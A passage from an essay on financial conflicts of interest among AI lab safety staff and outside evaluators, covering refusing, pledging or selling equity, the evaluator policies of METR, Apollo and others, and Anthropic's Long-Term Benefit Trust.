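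No large lab is publicly known to have adopted the proposal. One reader welcomed it partly because labs could easily implement it, so outsiders could learn something from whether they did. But the labs' inaction is weak evidence, because a lab might refuse either to protect its share price from its own evaluators or because it thinks cash would make evaluators harder to recruit and easier to ignore.

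### Refusing equity

An employee whose lab will not change its pay can still turn down the equity. Joe Carlsmith publicly considered this when he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes Claude's intended character and values. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he thought AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. A commenter, Scholl, asked why he felt comfortable taking equity when he might one day have to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe.

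Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real. Equity could bias his judgement without his noticing, and even if he judged the facts correctly, it could give him a reason to prefer what was best for shareholders over what was best for the world. He agreed that refusing the equity would go far towards solving both problems and would let outsiders see that he had no such bias. He added that a salary could still influence him, because an employee may avoid causing trouble to protect it.

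He weighed this against the amount of money, which was too large for him to turn down casually. He mentioned what he could donate, but also security, the freedom to fund his own projects, and help for his family and perhaps children. He said he was giving weight to selfish as well as altruistic reasons.

He was also unsure what norm his refusal would promote, and he separated four policies:

1. No employee of a leading lab holds equity, and everyone receives cash.
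2. Only safety staff receive cash, and their total pay matches that of other staff.
3. Safety staff simply earn much less than their colleagues.
4. Labs change nothing, and safety staff face informal pressure to take large pay cuts by refusing equity.

Safety staff can end up without equity in three ways, and people often argue for one as though it were another. If the lab replaces equity with equal cash, it removes the conflict at its own expense. If the lab requires safety staff to accept less, the researchers bear the cost, and Carlsmith worried that strong candidates with only a moderate interest in safety would choose other work. If one person refuses equity, the lab's pay policy stays the same, though a few prominent refusals might pressure the lab to change it.

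Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for the time being, assuming he stayed long enough for it to vest, and to keep reconsidering. He intended to live so that he would be comfortable if he left Anthropic or its shares collapsed. He also owned public stocks that tend to rise when AI does well, so refusing Anthropic's shares would not have removed his financial interest in the industry.

He did not discuss the downsides of waiting. Anthropic's valuation has risen about eightfold since shortly before he joined, so giving up his shares today would probably cost him several times what it would have then. The Israeli experiment also suggests that owning assets can influence people's opinions within weeks, and he is now reconsidering as a shareholder.

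Another Anthropic employee in the discussion was less worried, having pushed internally for things that would cost the company money without any memory of thinking about equity. To this employee, friends, colleagues and living in Berkeley or San Francisco seemed to distort judgement far more. Someone replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, and the employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to be convinced. If equity influences people unconsciously, the employee's memory is no evidence either way, but colleagues and friends could well matter more than money.

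One participant thought refusing equity would matter more for Carlsmith than for most employees, because he was more likely to end up in a role that required the public's trust. Another thought a speaker addressing outsiders does best to hold no equity, because outsiders struggle to tell what is in a lab's interest and many believe that warnings of extinction are good for business. Colleagues already know that a pause would hurt the share price, so this participant thought an employee who can tell them she would lose as much as they would may be more persuasive than one with nothing to lose.

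### Pledging equity to charity

Like its co-founders, some of Anthropic's staff have pledged equity to charity, and the company has encouraged them by adding to their donations. According to the employee who discussed equity with Carlsmith, relatively early staff could pledge up to half of their equity for a three-to-one match, while later staff could pledge up to a quarter for a one-to-one match. The terms varied from person to person. This employee had signed a legally binding pledge of half, a firmer commitment than the founders' revocable pledges.

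A pledge reduces what the donor personally gains from a higher share price, but she may also care about the charities. Suppose an early employee owns $2 million of shares and pledges half, and the company adds three shares for every share she gives. She keeps $1 million of shares and her charities are due $4 million. If the price rises by 10 per cent, she gains $100,000 and the charities gain $400,000. Without the pledge, she would have gained $200,000 and the charities nothing. If she values a dollar for her charities as much as a dollar for herself, the pledge has made a rise in the share price worth two and a half times as much to her.

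The employee accepted that money pledged to charity was still a source of bias, but argued that individual pledges hardly changed it, because colleagues with similar views on giving had pledged vastly larger sums to similar causes. Someone who wants those causes to have money already has nearly the full incentive to want Anthropic to succeed, whatever she owns. If this is true, pledges are a poor remedy, because an employee could give away every share and still hope that the price goes up.

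Tax planning can increase the exposure further. Many employees who could sell shares in earlier rounds seem to have used the proceeds to exercise more options, because this greatly increased what they could give away later if the price rose. At the average exercise price, an employee could buy 100,000 shares for $289,000, and those shares were worth $8.3 million when Anthropic listed. An employee who did this to give more to charity ended up owning more of the company than if she had donated the cash.

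Some people in the discussion were disappointed that nobody seemed to have done anything interesting with the money yet. One objected that being a rich philanthropist is pointless if AI destroys the world before the money is spent. The employee answered that colleagues had made substantial plans, but these were mostly still confidential, so outsiders can't check the claim.

A pledge to donate shares ends the donor's interest in their price only when someone sells them. She could give the shares to a charity, or to a fund that makes grants on her advice, with an instruction to sell at once. The sale would fix the amount for the charities, so she would have no reason to hope for a rise on their behalf. She would also give up any later growth, which is why donors who expect the company to do well tend to wait.

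Founders face an additional difficulty because giving up their shares can affect who governs the company. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Holden Karnofsky gave this as one reason his wife, Daniela Amodei, was not planning to give up all her Anthropic equity, which carried voting rights. He also said that the decision was hers, and he thought it would barely reduce his conflict of interest, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to Anthropic's president. He is right about that, but his argument applies to very few people, since most employees have neither a founder's votes nor a spouse who runs the lab.

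### Selling

*Divestment* means selling, giving away or renouncing a stake. Selling is the simplest form, because it removes the interest in the share price and leaves the employee with cash. Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work.

Staff at a private lab can sell their equity only when the company lets them. In late 2025, the Anthropic employee who had pledged half wrote that they had not yet had a chance to turn any of the equity into cash.

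Going public did not quickly remove the conflict at Anthropic, because the lock-up leaves even employees who are determined to divest with a large stake for the first few months. A researcher with $2 million of vested shares who decided on the first day of trading to divest completely could sell $200,000 worth immediately and another $700,000 after the company publishes its annual results. She would have to keep the remaining $1.1 million for longer and then normally sell it through a plan fixed in advance.

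Selling can also prove expensive. Shares that an employee sold for $200,000 in the April tender offer were worth about $640,000 at the listing price seven months later. Unless her lab pays her in cash, she will also have to keep selling new shares as her grants vest. The Israeli experiment suggests that her opinions may not change back as soon as the shares are gone.

### Rules at outside evaluators

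Organisations that evaluate labs can decide whose money they accept and what their staff may own. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading labs. It does accept free access to the labs' models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It has committed to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies.

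That commitment matters for people like Joe Benton, who moved to METR from Anthropic. If he owned Anthropic shares when he left, the lock-up would have stopped him from selling all of them by December. METR would then have to keep him off its assessments of Anthropic or disclose in them that he holds shares.

Independence from the labs is expensive. Barnes has written that METR has to compete with them for staff because it needs people who understand the latest safety research and who might otherwise work at the labs. METR has not taken payment from labs for its evaluations and, as a non-profit, has no shares to offer.

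Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, charges the companies it works for. Its policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), bars employees from evaluating any company in which they have a financial interest. Apollo refuses work where the fee depends on the result, and it accepts no other grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. These rules deal with employees' shares more explicitly than METR's public summary does. But a lab that dislikes Apollo's findings can hire another evaluator next time, a problem METR does not have.

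An organisation can also limit its dependence on AI developers by capping the income it takes from them. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, promises in *We are committed to transparency* that no more than 10 per cent of its annual revenue will come from for-profit AI developers. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, forbids its staff to trade in companies on a restricted list. A trading ban prevents employees from profiting from inside knowledge, but it does not require them to divest. It might stop someone who already owned shares in a publicly traded company on the list from selling them.

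AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage co-founded, is more open to the labs' money than METR. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage named its other funders but identified the lab staff among them only as "several non-executive employees and alums". He said that no donor provides a majority of its funding, and that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered it free use of their models. The announcement sets no rule on what AVERI's staff may own.

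AVERI has less need than METR to refuse gifts from lab employees, because it mainly designs audit standards and does not aim to be the industry's auditor. Even so, the two organisations' policies on these gifts differ sharply. METR's refusal means its readers do not have to judge donors' motives, but it also rules out what may become one of the largest sources of money for AI safety, since Anthropic's staff have pledged billions.

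### Trustees without equity

Anthropic has applied the strictest rule to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. They hold no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time and service, Anthropic said when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined them in 2026. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The trust owns a special class of shares that lets it elect directors, but these carry only a very small financial claim, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

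Trustees with no stake can approve a costly delay without losing money, but it is less certain that they could impose one. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's arrangements, and the required majority grows over time. Before the listing, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized the company for not publishing the details or showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trustees also depend on the company's staff for much of what they know about its models, and most of those staff own shares.

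### What would each remedy do to a $2 million stake?

Suppose an early Anthropic employee owns $2 million of vested shares and the price falls by 20 per cent after a safety decision. The table shows how much she would still lose under each remedy. The donation row assumes she pledges half her shares, with a three-to-one match in shares.

| Remedy | Her loss if the price falls 20% | What it leaves in place | Who has tried it |
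|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | $400,000 | The whole incentive, and doubt about its direction | Karnofsky, Markov and Coxon, each in part |
| Cash pay from now on | $400,000 on old shares, nothing on new pay | Executives' stakes and her dependence on her salary | No large lab is known to have |
| Refusing equity from the start | $0 | Salary, colleagues and other AI investments | Anthropic's trustees, who hold none |
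| Pledging half to charity | $200,000, while her charities lose $800,000 | A wish for the charities' shares to rise | Anthropic's co-founders and some staff |
| Selling all that the first two lock-up windows allow | $220,000 | Locked-up shares and new grants | Barnes, who sold all her OpenAI equity |
| Staying out of the decision | $400,000 | The stake, but not her influence on the verdict | Apollo Research |

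For an evaluator inside a lab, the easiest effective remedy is probably to pay her only in cash from now on and keep her out of release decisions until she has sold her old shares. A lab could do this for a few dozen people without changing anyone else's contract, but not for its chief executive, who has to take part in those decisions. An employee who only writes essays has much less influence on what her lab does, so full disclosure may be enough for her. She would lose some privacy, but she could include the disclosure in her next essay without asking her employer to change how it pays her.
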